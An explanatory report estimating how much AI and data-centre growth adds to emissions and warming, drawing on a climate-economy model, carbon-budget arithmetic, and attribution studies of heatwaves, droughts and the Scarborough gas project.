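The IEA expects AI-driven growth to add 1% to 4% to world energy demand in 2035, while AI could save 3%. The two percentages don't measure exactly the same total, but combining them suggests a net effect between a 2% fall and a 1% rise, before counting data centres.

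Both figures also depend on how widely businesses adopt AI. If they use it widely enough to achieve the full savings, growth will probably be near the top of its range. If they hardly use it, both effects will be small. AI could deliver the savings without much of the growth only if it spread through factories and grids but barely raised output, which would be surprising.

### AI in a climate-economy model

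Ye and colleagues' version of DICE combines computing, savings and growth in one calculation. Their model adds an AI sector, which uses its own capital and workers, to the rest of the economy. The sector's output raises productivity and automates some work, so the whole economy grows faster. A simplified form of the equation for emissions is:

Emissions = (1 − A) × (1 − S) × (c × K + c<sub>AI</sub> × K<sub>AI</sub>)

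K is ordinary capital, such as factories and vehicles, and K<sub>AI</sub> is the AI sector's capital. Their carbon intensities, c and c<sub>AI</sub>, are the emissions per dollar of capital per year. S is the share of emissions that AI's uses prevent, and A is the share that climate policy prevents. AI raises emissions by increasing both kinds of capital and lowers them by increasing S.

Ye and colleagues set S so that AI's uses prevent about 3 billion tonnes in 2035, midway between the estimates by the IEA and by Stern and colleagues. S can't rise above 10%, however much AI the economy uses.

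Climate policy in the main scenario is weak. The average carbon price is $6 a tonne in 2020 and rises by 2.5% a year to about $13 in 2050.

| Results under weak climate policy | No added AI growth | AI like earlier computing | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per person in 2100 | 1.8% a year | 2.1% a year | 4.1% a year |
| Emissions added by economic growth in 2100 (billion tonnes) | | 12.8 | 21.2 |
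| Emissions added by computing in 2100 | | 9.9 | 40.4 |
| Emissions prevented by AI's uses in 2100 | | 8.3 | 12.3 |
| Total emissions in 2100 | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Warming in 2100 | 3.4°C | 3.5°C | 4.2°C |
| Highest warming after 2100 | 5.4°C | 6.4°C | 6.9°C |

The emissions prevented are the difference between the other rows. AI adds 0.1°C of warming by 2100 in the slower case and 0.8°C in the faster one. The increase in the slower case is small despite an extra 14 billion tonnes a year because most of the extra emissions come late in the century. It grows to 1°C by the time warming peaks.

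In the faster case, the AI boom initially lowers emissions from the rest of the economy because investors put money into AI instead of factories, while emissions from computing rise.

Ye and colleagues also calculated that AI's uses would have to cut the world's carbon intensity by about 28% in the slower case and 90% in the faster one to offset AI's other effects on emissions. Even Stern and colleagues' highest estimate of the savings, 5.4 billion tonnes, is about a tenth of the world's current greenhouse gas emissions.

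### Testing the 10 billion tonnes from computing

In the slower case, computing emits 9.9 billion tonnes in 2100. That is 28 times the IEA's projection for all data centres in 2035, so the figure is worth checking.

The calculation starts in 2020 with $0.95 trillion of AI capital and 220 million tonnes of emissions, or 0.23 kg per dollar. AI capital grows 54-fold to $51.5 trillion in 2050. Its carbon intensity falls 3.4 times as fast as the rest of the economy's at first, but this advantage disappears by 2050. If the rest of the economy's carbon intensity falls by about 1.5% a year until then, that of AI capital drops to roughly a third of its starting value, and computing emits about 4 billion tonnes in 2050. If both carbon intensities then fall by 1% a year, AI capital has to reach about $200 trillion for computing to emit 9.9 billion tonnes in 2100.

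The two figures in the starting ratio differ in scope. The 220 million tonnes covers emissions from all data centres around 2020, including the manufacture of their equipment, though most of them did little AI work, while the $0.95 trillion covers only investment in AI.

A rough calculation from present-day costs suggests that the ratio is moderately too high. An AI data centre costs around $45,000 per kilowatt, or about $35,000 in the 2019 dollars that the model uses. At 70% of full power, each kilowatt uses 6.1 MWh a year. Generating that electricity emits about 2.3 tonnes at 0.37 tonnes per megawatt-hour, the average rate that the IEA's projection implies. Adding another 75% for manufacturing, as in Microsoft's accounts, gives 0.11 kg per dollar, compared with about 0.17 in the model for 2026. Using the lower figure throughout would reduce the 9.9 billion tonnes to about 6.5 billion.

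The model's assumption about the second half of the century matters more. From 2050, it has AI's carbon intensity fall no faster than that of the rest of the economy, although data centres run on electricity, which is easier to clean up than steelmaking or aviation. Ye and colleagues cite an IEA projection that the carbon intensity of the world's electricity will fall by 3.6% a year between 2025 and 2027. If AI's carbon intensity fell at that rate after 2050, rather than at 1% a year, computing would emit about 2.6 billion tonnes in 2100.

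The 9.9 billion tonnes is therefore better read as an estimate of what would happen if the world invested heavily in AI for 80 years while progress in cleaning up its electricity slowed. That is possible under the weak policies the scenario assumes, but the figure looks too high as a forecast.

In the model, AI would still add to emissions even if computing emitted far less. If computing emitted 2.6 billion tonnes, the slower case would emit about 8 billion tonnes more in 2100 than a world without AI, compared with 14 billion in the published result. With no emissions from computing, it would still emit about 5 billion tonnes more, because growth would add more emissions than the savings would remove.

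The estimate of emissions from AI-driven growth may be too low. For the slower case, Ye and colleagues assumed that AI raises productivity by only 0.265% over a decade, half of an already cautious estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu. Most of the other estimates they surveyed are several times higher. But even without added AI growth, emissions in the model reach 61.8 billion tonnes in 2100, about 50% more than today. Growth would add less to emissions if the world were getting cleaner.

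### What a carbon price changes

Ye and colleagues ran the same cases with stronger climate policies. One sets an "optimal" carbon price, at which cutting another tonne of emissions would cost as much as the damage that tonne would cause. Another holds warming to 2°C regardless of cost.

| Highest warming this century | No added AI growth | AI like earlier computing | AI like an industrial revolution |
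|---|---|---|---|
| Weak policy | 3.4°C | 3.5°C | 4.2°C |
| Optimal carbon price | 2.6°C | 2.8°C | 3.3°C |
| 2°C limit | 2.0°C | 2.0°C | 2.0°C |

In both AI cases, the optimal price prevents far more warming than AI adds in the slower case. With that price, the slower case ends up 0.6°C cooler than a world with weak policy and no added AI growth, but the faster case is only 0.1°C cooler.

Even under the optimal carbon price, AI adds 0.2°C in the slower case, slightly more than under weak policy. This is because AI in the model makes people better protected against storms and heat, so each tonne emitted does less damage and the optimal price is lower, at $105 a tonne in 2050 compared with $132 without AI. If AI provides less protection than the model assumes, the optimal price would be higher.

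Under the 2°C limit, AI growth raises the cost of meeting the limit instead of adding warming. The world would spend $3.2 trillion on cutting emissions in 2050 without added AI growth, $3.4 trillion in the slower case and $9.8 trillion in the faster one. The world would also be much richer in the faster case and could more easily afford this, but the result depends on governments keeping to the limit as the cost triples.

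## How extra carbon dioxide becomes extra warming

Every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide causes about 0.45°C of warming. At that rate, keeping one coal plant open for five extra years adds less than a hundred-thousandth of a degree, and all the world's data centres together will add roughly a thousandth of a degree between 2026 and 2035. This warming is tiny, but it lasts for centuries even if the delay that caused it is short.

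### Why the total matters

Warming depends on how much carbon dioxide people have emitted in total and hardly at all on when they emitted it. Scientists call the warming per tonne the transient climate response to cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, or TCRE.

About 44% of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays in the air, a share that has barely changed in sixty years, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* for the IPCC's 2021 report (Allan, Arias and colleagues). Plants, soils and the ocean absorb the rest. If emissions stopped, the land and ocean would keep absorbing carbon dioxide, which would cool the planet. But the deep ocean has warmed less than the surface, and as it catches up, it will draw down less heat, which would warm the surface. These two effects roughly cancel. The IPCC's central estimate is that carbon dioxide causes no further warming or cooling once emissions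 reach net zero, according to the climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2021).

A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted today causes about as much warming as a tonne emitted in 1950 because two effects roughly cancel. Each extra tonne in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before, because the carbon dioxide already there absorbs much of the radiation that the new tonne could absorb. But as emissions accumulate, the land and ocean take up a smaller share of each tonne, so more of it stays in the air.

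Neither cancellation is necessarily exact. *TCRE and ZEC Assessment Workshop* (Jones, Friedlingstein and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens after emissions stop as a "fine balance between strong opposing behaviour" and reports growing evidence that the outcome depends on how much the planet has already warmed.

### What a temporary delay leaves behind

Suppose a coal plant emitting 4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year closes in 2031 instead of 2026. After 2031, yearly emissions are the same as if it had closed on time, but total emissions are 20 million tonnes higher, so the planet is slightly warmer in 2050 and still slightly warmer in 2150. Abram, Maher and colleagues point out in *Quantifying the regional to global climate impacts of individual fossil fuel projects* that, in model experiments, warming from past emissions persists for many centuries after emissions stop. The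 plant's smog, by contrast, clears within weeks of its closure. The argument that a delay lasts only a few years is therefore stronger for air pollution than for carbon dioxide.

Only cutting emissions elsewhere or removing carbon dioxide from the air can undo the extra warming. Allan and colleagues note that if cuts are delayed, they must be deeper and faster to stay under the same limit. For example, if the world could emit another 130 billion tonnes and cut its current 42 billion tonnes a year in a straight line, it would have to reach zero in about six years. After one more year at 42 billion tonnes, it would have to reach zero about four years from then.

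Carbon removal is currently far too small to help much. Methods other than tree planting offset less than 30 minutes of the world's fossil emissions each year, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). That is about 2 million tonnes a year, so cancelling the 20 million tonnes from one delayed coal plant would take all of this removal for at least nine years. If removal did lower atmospheric carbon dioxide, global temperature would start to fall within a few years, but the sea would keep rising for centuries.

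### The formula

Expressed in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide, the relationship is:

Warming in °C = billions of tonnes × 0.00045

The IPCC's likely range for the multiplier is 0.00027 to 0.00063, where "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. Abram and colleagues explain that the statistics behind this range cover 90% of the possible values. The IPCC gave it a weaker label because the calculations leave out parts of the climate system. The central estimate didn't change between the IPCC's 2018 and 2021 reports, but the range narrowed by about a quarter.

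The amount of warming per tonne of carbon dioxide is about as uncertain as the emissions. Growth in US data centres probably added 13 to 32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, which causes 0.000006 to 0.000014°C of warming at the central estimate of warming per tonne. Combining the lowest emissions with the lowest warming per tonne, and the highest with the highest, widens the range to 0.0000035 to 0.00002°C.

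The multiplier is the same for every source of fossil carbon dioxide, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them. If the true value is 0.00063, data centres cause 40% more warming than under the central estimate, and so do cars and steelworks.

### Why scientists use it for small amounts

Scientists derived the formula from emissions of hundreds of billions of tonnes, and no instrument could detect the warming from one power plant. Abram and colleagues nevertheless applied it to Scarborough, a gas project off north-west Australia that will emit about 876 million tonnes over its life. They estimate it will add 0.00039°C of warming, with a likely range of 0.00024 to 0.00055°C. The developer had argued that the project's emissions were negligible and that nobody could link them to climate change.

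Abram and colleagues give good reasons for using the formula on this scale. Carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere, so its source doesn't matter, and each molecule absorbs heat in the same way. They also found the same near-linear relationship between a single year's emissions and that year's added warming. The IPCC hasn't identified a minimum amount of emissions below which the relationship stops holding.

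Arithmetic also supports the conclusion that small sources cause warming. If 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide cause 0.45°C of warming and come from 50,000 sources of 20 million tonnes each, the average source causes 0.000009°C. If none of the sources caused any warming, together they could not cause 0.45°C.

The average damage per tonne of carbon dioxide is a sensible estimate even if the climate contains thresholds. An ice sheet might survive one amount of warming and collapse after slightly more, in which case most tonnes would do little damage and one would do an enormous amount. Since nobody knows which tonne that would be, each one carries a small chance of crossing the threshold.

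Researchers can't easily use a climate model to measure the warming from a small amount of extra carbon dioxide. Jones and colleagues discussed simulating a single pulse of the gas, but natural variation in the weather hides the effect of a small pulse, so researchers have to run the model many times and average the results.

### What could make the formula wrong

Thawing permafrost could make the true warming higher. Arctic soils that stay frozen all year hold about twice as much carbon as the atmosphere, and microbes release some of it as carbon dioxide or methane when the ground thaws. Allan and colleagues report model estimates of this release equivalent to 14 to 175 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for each degree of warming. At the central multiplier, 1,000 billion tonnes of human emissions would cause 0.45°C of warming, which would release another 6 to 79 billion tonnes from the permafrost.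 That would make the warming about 1% to 8% larger, which is much less than the uncertainty in the multiplier.

The models don't show a temperature at which thawing permafrost would set off runaway warming, but the permafrost could keep releasing carbon for hundreds of years. Abram and colleagues warn that a rapid thaw would push warming above what the formula predicts.

The formula is also less reliable in a much hotter world. The IPCC has high confidence in the near-linear relationship up to at least 2°C of warming. Beyond that, feedbacks may strengthen, and *A stable hothouse triggered by a tipping mechanism* (2026) points out that high emissions may then cause more warming than the formula predicts. However, models give different results for what happens in a hot world after emissions stop. In a NASA model, the planet cools more if it was hotter when emissions stopped, which other models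 don't show.

The formula's weaker support at high warming makes little difference for a coal plant that closes in 2031, but it could matter for AI's emissions late in the century. With weak climate policy, Ye and colleagues' model projects 3.4°C of warming by 2100 even without added growth from AI, which is well outside the range where the formula is best supported.

Jones and colleagues want the next scientific assessment to consider how high the multiplier could plausibly be, even if nobody can say how likely such a value is. One of their examples combines a very sensitive climate with thawing permafrost and the loss of much of the Amazon forest.

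### Four cases

A 1 GW coal plant running at half its maximum output generates 4.4 TWh a year. If it closes five years late, it generates 21.9 TWh in that time. At 0.92 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, it emits about 20 million tonnes, which adds 0.000009°C of warming.

That is the plant's own output, and its effect depends on what would have happened otherwise.

| If the coal plant had closed on time | Extra carbon dioxide (million tonnes) | Extra warming (°C) |
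|---|---|---|
| Nobody would have needed its electricity, or new clean plants would have replaced it | 20 | 0.000009 |
| Typical gas plants would have replaced it (0.36 tonnes per MWh) | 12 | 0.0000055 |
| Older gas plants would have replaced it (0.6 tonnes per MWh) | 7 | 0.000003 |
| Another coal plant would have replaced it | 0 | 0 |

The first row shows the data centre's effect if the data centre uses as much electricity as the coal plant generates and the plant stays open only because of that demand. Without the data centre, the plant could have closed without any other plant having to run more. The other rows apply when the government orders a plant to stay open and the demand would have been there anyway.

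A new 1 GW gas plant running at 60% of its maximum output for 30 years generates 158 TWh. At 0.36 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, it emits about 57 million tonnes and adds 0.000026°C of warming. That is nearly three times as much warming as the delayed coal plant causes, although the gas plant emits less than half as much each year. The coal plant would have to stay open for 14 extra years to cause the same warming.

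The new plant's effect is smaller if it replaces a dirtier source. If it displaces coal power that would otherwise have run for five more years before clean power replaced it, it avoids about 24 million tonnes of coal emissions, and its net addition falls to 33 million tonnes.

An extra 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year for ten years totals 1 billion tonnes, which adds 0.00045°C of warming. Carter and colleagues' high case for US data centres implies slightly more than 100 million extra tonnes in 2030, so this scenario is realistic for a large boom in one country.

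The IEA expects carbon dioxide emissions from the world's data centres to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035. If they rise steadily from about 175 million tonnes in 2025, they would total 2.7 billion tonnes from 2026 to 2035, causing roughly 0.001°C of warming.

This last case counts all of the data centres' emissions, including those unrelated to AI, and doesn't measure how much the data centres delay the phase-out. If their emissions had stayed at 175 million tonnes a year, they would still have emitted 1.75 billion tonnes over ten years, so growth accounts for just under 1 billion tonnes, or 0.0004°C of warming. The IEA probably uses average emission rates, and doubling the growth to allow for this gives nearly 0.0009°C.

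### Compared with the warming so far

Human-caused warming reached 1.37°C above the 1850–1900 average in 2025 and is rising by 0.27°C a decade, according to *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026). The last column of the table shows how long the world takes to warm by the same amount at that rate.

| Case | Carbon dioxide (billion tonnes) | Warming (°C) | Likely range (°C) | Equivalent time |
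|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal plant, five extra years | 0.020 | 0.000009 | 0.000005–0.000013 | 3 hours |
| New gas plant, 30 years | 0.057 | 0.000026 | 0.000015–0.000036 | 8 hours |
| 100 million tonnes a year for ten years | 1.0 | 0.00045 | 0.00027–0.00063 | 6 days |
| All data centres, 2026–2035 | 2.7 | 0.0012 | 0.0007–0.0017 | 16 days |

So ten years of emissions from every data centre in the world would cause any given level of warming to arrive about two weeks sooner. Ye and colleagues' model projects 0.1°C and 0.8°C of extra warming by 2100. These figures are far larger because they cover the rest of the century and include emissions from faster economic growth.

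The figures in the table are too small to confirm with temperature records. The margin of error for the world's average temperature in 2025 is 0.13°C, about a hundred times the warming from all data centres over ten years. *Global Carbon Budget 2026* (2026) puts the world's emissions in 2025 at 42.8 billion tonnes, give or take 3.2 billion, a margin larger than data centres' emissions for the decade.

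### The remaining carbon budget

The remaining carbon budget is the carbon dioxide that people can still emit while keeping warming below a chosen level with a chosen probability. Forster and colleagues estimate that 130 billion tonnes remained at the start of 2026 for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. At 42 billion tonnes a year, the world would use it up in a little over three years.

The calculation starts from average human-caused warming of 1.24°C over 2016–2025 and allows another 0.10°C for future changes in methane, sulphur and other pollutants. That leaves 0.16°C for carbon dioxide before warming reaches 1.5°C, or about 360 billion tonnes at 0.45°C per 1,000 billion. It then subtracts the 213 billion tonnes that people emitted between the middle and the end of that decade, and 7 billion for permafrost and similar feedbacks. These rounded figures leave nearer 140 billion tonnes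 than 130 billion, which gives an idea of the estimate's precision.

Other estimates of the same budget differ by much more than data centres emit. Last year's edition of the Global Carbon Project's estimate was 170 billion tonnes from January 2026, and the project gave 150 billion in November 2026.

Data centres' 2.7 billion tonnes would cause about a thousandth of a degree of warming, however much of the carbon budget remains. They would use about 2% of a 130-billion-tonne budget, but that percentage is a misleading measure of warming because it rises as the budget runs out. Forster and colleagues put the equivalent budget at the start of 2020 at about 500 billion tonnes, of which the same emissions would have been only 0.5%.

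The 1.5°C budget is also becoming less useful as a limit. The UN Environment Programme now considers a temporary breach of 1.5°C "inevitable", according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). If so, AI's emissions can't determine whether the world stays below 1.5°C. They will slightly increase the overshoot and the amount of carbon dioxide that would have to be removed to bring the temperature back down. Data centres' emissions over the decade are about a quarter of one percent of the 1,055 billion tonnes that the Global Carbon Project allowed for 2°C.

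### Sulphur from coal

The formula covers only carbon dioxide. At today's emissions it gives about 0.019°C of warming a year, or 70% of the actual rate. Most of the rest comes from other greenhouse gases and from falling levels of an air pollutant that cools the planet.

Burning coal releases its sulphur as sulphur dioxide, which turns into tiny particles that reflect sunlight and brighten clouds. Rain washes the particles out of the air within days or weeks, so their cooling effect ends soon after the pollution does. Forster and colleagues estimate that long-lived greenhouse gases alone would have warmed the world by more than 1.6°C by 2025, and that other human influences, mainly these particles, offset part of that warming. Ships' sulphur emissions fell from 10.4 to 2.0 million tonnes in 2020 under stricter fuel rules, and the wider decline in sulphur emissions since 2019 has added to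 warming.

By a rough calculation, sulphur seems to matter a lot for the delayed coal plant. In Forster and colleagues' figures, all human influences together add 3.10 watts of heating per square metre and have caused 1.37°C of warming, while particles reduce the heating by 0.96 watts per square metre. At the same ratio of warming to heating, particles cool the world by about 0.4°C. If sulphur dioxide causes all of that cooling, and people emit about 80 million tonnes of it a year, then each million tonnes a year cools the world by about 0.005°C.

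If the coal plant emits 1 kg of sulphur dioxide per megawatt-hour, or 4,400 tonnes a year, the sulphur dioxide cools the world by about 0.00002°C while the plant runs. That is more than twice the 0.000009°C of warming that the plant's carbon dioxide adds over five years. A plant with better pollution controls that emits 0.2 kg per megawatt-hour would cool the world by about 0.000005°C. These cooling figures are probably too high, because the climate takes years to respond fully to a change in pollution.

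Keeping a dirty coal plant open could cool the planet very slightly for a few years because of its sulphur pollution. Once the plant closes, the cooling fades within a few years, but the warming from its carbon dioxide remains. The brief cooling is a poor reason to keep the plant open, especially since the sulphur also harms the people who breathe it.

### Methane from gas

Natural gas is mostly methane, a much stronger greenhouse gas than carbon dioxide, and some of it leaks from wells and pipelines. Methane breaks down in the air within a few decades, so its warming depends on how fast people are emitting it now rather than on total past emissions. For that reason, Abram and colleagues left methane out of their estimate for Scarborough.

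The new gas plant in the second case burns about 0.7 million tonnes of methane a year. If another 2% leaks before reaching the plant, that is 14,000 tonnes a year. Based on Forster and colleagues' figures, people emit about 330 million tonnes of methane a year, and the methane they have added to the air directly causes about 0.25°C of warming. If warming is proportional to emissions, the leak would add about 0.00001°C by the end of the plant's life, on top of the 0.000026°C from its carbon dioxide. The actual warming would be greater because methane also helps to form ozone, another greenhouse gas. Coal mines leak methane too, so the figure for the delayed coal plant also omits some warming.

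Methane also affects the carbon budget. Forster and colleagues' 130 billion tonnes assumes that the world cuts its methane emissions by about half between 2020 and 2050. If it doesn't, the budget for carbon dioxide is smaller. Gas plants that open now could still be using wells and pipelines that leak methane in the 2050s.

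## How extra warming changes the risk of disasters

All the world's data centres together will cause roughly 0.001°C of extra warming between 2026 and 2035. That would make severe hot days about 0.1% more frequent and change heavy rain, drought and storms by less. No weather station could detect the difference, but because it would affect billions of people, it could cause hundreds or thousands of deaths over the century.

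### Hot days

Warming moves the whole range of daily temperatures upwards, which makes hot extremes more common and cold ones rarer, as the IPCC's *AR6 WGI FAQ Chapter 11* explains. The relative change in frequency is largest for the most extreme temperatures. Suppose the hottest day of the year in a town averages 34°C, with a standard deviation of 1.5°C from year to year. It passes 36°C in about 9% of years. If the town warms by 1°C and nothing else changes, that rises to about 25%.

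The IPCC's *AR6 WGI SPM Stand Alone*, the summary of its 2021 assessment, gives worldwide averages for land. A day so hot that it came once in ten years in 1850–1900 comes 4.1 times in ten years at 1.5°C of warming and 5.6 times at 2°C. That is 1.5 more such days per decade for half a degree of warming, or 3 per degree. So an extra 0.001°C adds 0.003 days per decade to the 4.1, an increase of 0.07%. At any one place, that is an average of one extra hot day in about 3,300 years.

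The table does the same for other extremes. Its last column assumes a linear change between 1.5°C and 2°C. The cyclone figures come from the IPCC's full chapter on extreme weather, *AR6 WGI Chapter 11*.

| Extreme | At 1.5°C | At 2°C | Effect of an extra 0.001°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot day that used to come once in 10 years | 4.1 times in 10 years | 5.6 times | +0.07% |
| Hot day that used to come once in 50 years | 8.6 times in 50 years | 13.9 times | +0.12% |
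| One-day downpour that used to come once in 10 years | 1.5 times in 10 years | 1.7 times | +0.03% |
| Soil drought that used to come once in 10 years, in drying regions | 2.0 times in 10 years | 2.4 times | +0.04% |
| Rain rate in tropical cyclones | 11% higher | 14% higher | +0.005% |

The result for heat doesn't depend much on which climate model is right. The IPCC's likely ranges are 2.8 to 4.7 hot days per decade at 1.5°C and 3.8 to 6.0 at 2°C. Using the low end of both ranges, or the high end of both, still gives an increase of 0.06% to 0.07%.

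Local effects can be larger. In Western Europe, the hottest days are warming about three times as fast as the world on average, according to *Fossil fuel emissions have rapidly worsened European heatwaves* (2026), a rapid study of the June 2026 heatwave by the scientific group World Weather Attribution. The same weather pattern would have been about 3.5°C cooler in June 1976.

### One heatwave, with and without warming

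During that heatwave, temperatures passed 37°C in eastern England and beat a June record from 1976 by more than 1.5°C. *Climate change increases heat-health risks from 2026’s May and June heatwaves* (Barnes, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) used event attribution to estimate how much human-caused warming had contributed.

The study defined the event as the hottest three-day average of daily maximum temperatures across England and Wales, which was 29.8°C. Weather records suggest that such heat now occurs about once every 20 years, but the interval could be anywhere from 9 to 88 years because the records contain so few examples.

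The researchers then compared two sets of climate model simulations, one that includes greenhouse gases and other human influences and one with only natural influences. A heatwave this severe came once in 26 years in the first set and once in 147 years in the second. The ratio implies that human influence made the heatwave about 5.7 times as likely, with a range of 4.5 to 7.3.

Barnes and colleagues also used weather records to compare today with 1976, when the world was about 1.1°C cooler. A heatwave that now comes once in 100 years is 21 to 248 times as likely as it was then, depending on the dataset, with very wide margins of error. Heat extremes in Britain have risen faster than climate models simulate, so the researchers consider the model's figure conservative.

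The ratio also depends on how researchers define the event. If they count only June heatwaves, the model's ratio rises from 5.7 to about 16, because such heat is rarer so early in the summer. Researchers studying the same week can therefore publish very different ratios without disagreeing about the weather.

Barnes and colleagues estimated heat deaths by combining local temperatures with past evidence on how death rates rise with heat in each small area. They estimated 2,183 heat deaths in England and Wales over 11 days in June. When they repeated the calculation with the temperatures of a world without human-caused warming, the estimate fell by 825 deaths (range 441 to 1,230). Nobody has yet checked these statistical estimates against death certificates.

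About 38% of the people who died would have survived the same weather in a cooler world, where it would still have been hot enough to kill over 1,300. Warming also made the heatwave 5.7 times as likely, so it accounts for 82% of the likelihood of heat this extreme (1 − 1/5.7). For disaster risk, the share of deaths is usually the more useful figure.

If 1.4°C of warming caused 825 deaths in that heatwave, a thousandth of a degree caused about 0.6, assuming deaths rise in proportion to warming. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, since each added degree kills more people than the last. Event attribution can't detect an effect that small. It compares today's climate with one that has no human-caused warming, and any estimate for one source of emissions is calculated as a share of the result.

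Heat probably kills the most people in the places researchers know least about. They have good death records for 854 European cities but not for much of the tropics. Down To Earth's *Heatwaves were the deadliest climate disasters in 2025* reports that World Weather Attribution found that some heatwaves in the Amazon, Burkina Faso and Mali were almost ten times as likely as a decade earlier.

### Heavy rain and floods

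Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, so storms have more water to drop. The IPCC projects, with high confidence, that the heaviest daily rainfall will intensify by about 7% per degree. At that rate, an extra 0.001°C would add about 0.007 mm to a 100 mm downpour.

Warming can make extreme rain much more likely even when it makes the rain only slightly heavier. According to research cited in the IPCC chapter, recent warming made the rain that caused Japan's July 2018 floods about 7% heavier, and human-caused warming raised the probability of such rain from 0.22% to 2%, a ninefold increase.

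The evidence that warming worsens floods is weaker than the evidence that it worsens heavy rain, because flooding also depends on how wet the soil already is, how people manage the river and how much of the land they have paved. In *Attribution of extreme rainfall from Hurricane Harvey, August 2017* (2017), van Oldenborgh, van der Wiel and colleagues estimated that warming made the rainfall that flooded Houston about three times as likely. The IPCC chapter cites a study in which the city's growth raised the risk of the flooding by a factor of 21.

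Trends in rainfall are also harder to detect than trends in heat, because rainfall varies so much from year to year that a real trend can stay hidden for decades. For Western and Central Europe, the IPCC has only low confidence that people have contributed to the increase in heavy rain so far, but considers a further increase extremely likely at 4°C of warming.

### Drought and wildfire

Warmer air draws more water out of soil and plants, so a dry spell that farmers would once have got through can now ruin a harvest. In *Increasingly hot Europe faces more Severe Droughts* (2026), World Weather Attribution separated climate change's effect on rainfall from its effect on the air's demand for water. In Western Europe, climate change did not alter the chance of a dry April to June, but it raised the air's demand for water by about 7% and made soil as dry as in 2026 about five times as likely.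 In Eastern Europe, it made soil as dry as in 2026 about eleven times as likely.

ClimaMeter, a research project that uses a different method, estimated a roughly threefold increase for the European drought and attributed 10% of the damage to climate change. The two groups studied different areas and periods, so their figures needn't match, but the difference gives some idea of how uncertain a single attribution result is.

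World Weather Attribution also projects that another 1.4°C of warming would roughly double the likelihood of such dry soil in Western Europe. That is an increase of about 0.05% for 0.001°C of warming, close to the 0.04% in the table. The IPCC's figures cover only regions that are getting drier, and they range from 1.0 to 5.1 droughts per decade at 1.5°C.

The IPCC found that the dry fuel, heat and wind that fires need will coincide more often (Claims Journal, 2021). On 9 January 2026, strong winds over dry, overheated land created ideal conditions for bushfires in Victoria, Australia, during a heatwave that warming had made about five times as likely (Down To Earth, *Australia’s January heatwave was ‘five times more likely’ due to climate change*, 2026). By early summer, fires had burnt 116,000 hectares in Spain and 42,000 in France.

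The IPCC's summary doesn't give a worldwide change in burnt area per degree of warming. Any such figure would be doubtful, because burnt area also depends on whether someone or something starts a fire, how people have managed the forest, and how fast firefighters arrive. Warming clearly makes fire weather more common, but any estimate of the change in burnt area from 0.001°C of warming would be a guess.

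### Cyclones and coastal floods

Tropical cyclones draw their energy from warm seas. The IPCC has high confidence that, as the world warms, the strongest will have faster winds and a larger share will reach categories 4 and 5, the top of the scale. That share can rise even if the total number of storms doesn't. Cyclone rainfall increases by about 6 percentage points per degree of warming.

The sea rises because water expands as it warms and because ice on land melts, so storm surges start from a higher level. The IPCC projects a rise by 2100 of 0.32 to 0.62 m in a scenario with 1.8°C of warming and 0.63 to 1.01 m in one with 4.4°C. The midpoints of these ranges differ by about 13 cm per degree of warming, so an extra 0.001°C adds about 0.13 mm.

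Unlike the other hazards, sea level keeps rising for centuries after warming stops. The IPCC expects 2 to 3 m over 2,000 years if warming stops at 1.5°C and 2 to 6 m if it stops at 2°C. By the same method, 0.001°C would eventually add about 3 mm. The ranges overlap so much that the true figure could be close to zero or more than twice as large.

Coastal towns often flood when a storm surge, heavy rain and a full river coincide. The IPCC has medium confidence that this combination has already become more likely in some places and high confidence that the trend will continue.

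### What one gas project does

Australia's Scarborough gas project will emit 876 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and add about 0.00039°C of warming. Abram and colleagues (October 2025) then estimated how that warming would affect people and coral. For each kind of harm, they took the slope of its published relationship with warming and multiplied it by 0.00039. To get ranges, they repeated the calculation 100,000 times with values drawn from the uncertainty in each step.

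| Effect of the Scarborough project | Best estimate | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| People newly exposed to unprecedented heat | 516,000 | 308,000 to 732,000 |
| People left outside the "human climate niche" | 356,000 | 213,000 to 504,000 |
| Extra heat deaths in Europe by 2100 | 484 | 88 to 1,324 |
| Extra deaths in Europe after subtracting fewer cold deaths | 118 | −161 to 851 |
| Corals lost on the Great Barrier Reef in each mass bleaching | 16 million | 4.7 to 37 million |

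The human climate niche is the range of average temperatures in which most people have historically lived. "Unprecedented heat" means a year-round average temperature above 29°C, counting days and nights, which is hotter than almost anywhere people live now. In a world of 9.5 billion people, each degree of warming exposes roughly another 13.8% of the population to unprecedented heat.

The local average temperature for these 516,000 people would rise from just under 29°C to just over it, a change of well under a thousandth of a degree, which none of them would notice. The count is a fair way to divide the effect of a whole degree of warming among its sources, but it is a poor measure of how much worse life gets for each person.

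Similarly, the 16 million corals are about 0.006% of the roughly 265 billion on the reef, by the paper's assumptions. They still have value, but a reader who sees only the 16 million will imagine a much larger share of the reef.

The death estimates measure harm more directly. The 484 heat deaths, most of them in southern Europe, are spread over most of a century, or about six a year on a continent where heat killed more than 60,000 people in the summer of 2022. The project would also prevent about 366 cold deaths, mainly in the north, which offsets three-quarters of the heat deaths. The range for the net figure includes zero, so the project could save lives in Europe overall. Abram and colleagues assumed that people don't adapt to heat, which makes the estimate too high, but they left out every other continent and expect some to suffer more than Europe.

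The researchers conclude that the developer should have rated the project's climate risk "severe", the highest rating on its own scale, instead of "negligible". The University of Melbourne's press release about the research, *Each fossil fuel project linked to additional global warming*, wrongly describes the added warming as "measurable". The paper explains that a change so small cannot be measured directly.

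### Whether harm this small counts

Critics can reasonably object that no one will ever observe these effects, because no individual death can be traced to Scarborough or a data centre. But people accept unobservable effects elsewhere when the mechanism is well understood. If a factory releases a chemical that raises each person's cancer risk by one in a million, and ten million people breathe it, about ten will get cancer because of it, though no doctor will know which ten. Such estimates depend on the slope, meaning how much the effect grows with each unit of the cause. The evidence for the slope is very good for carbon dioxide and temperature. For temperature and deaths, it is good in Europe and poor in much of the world.

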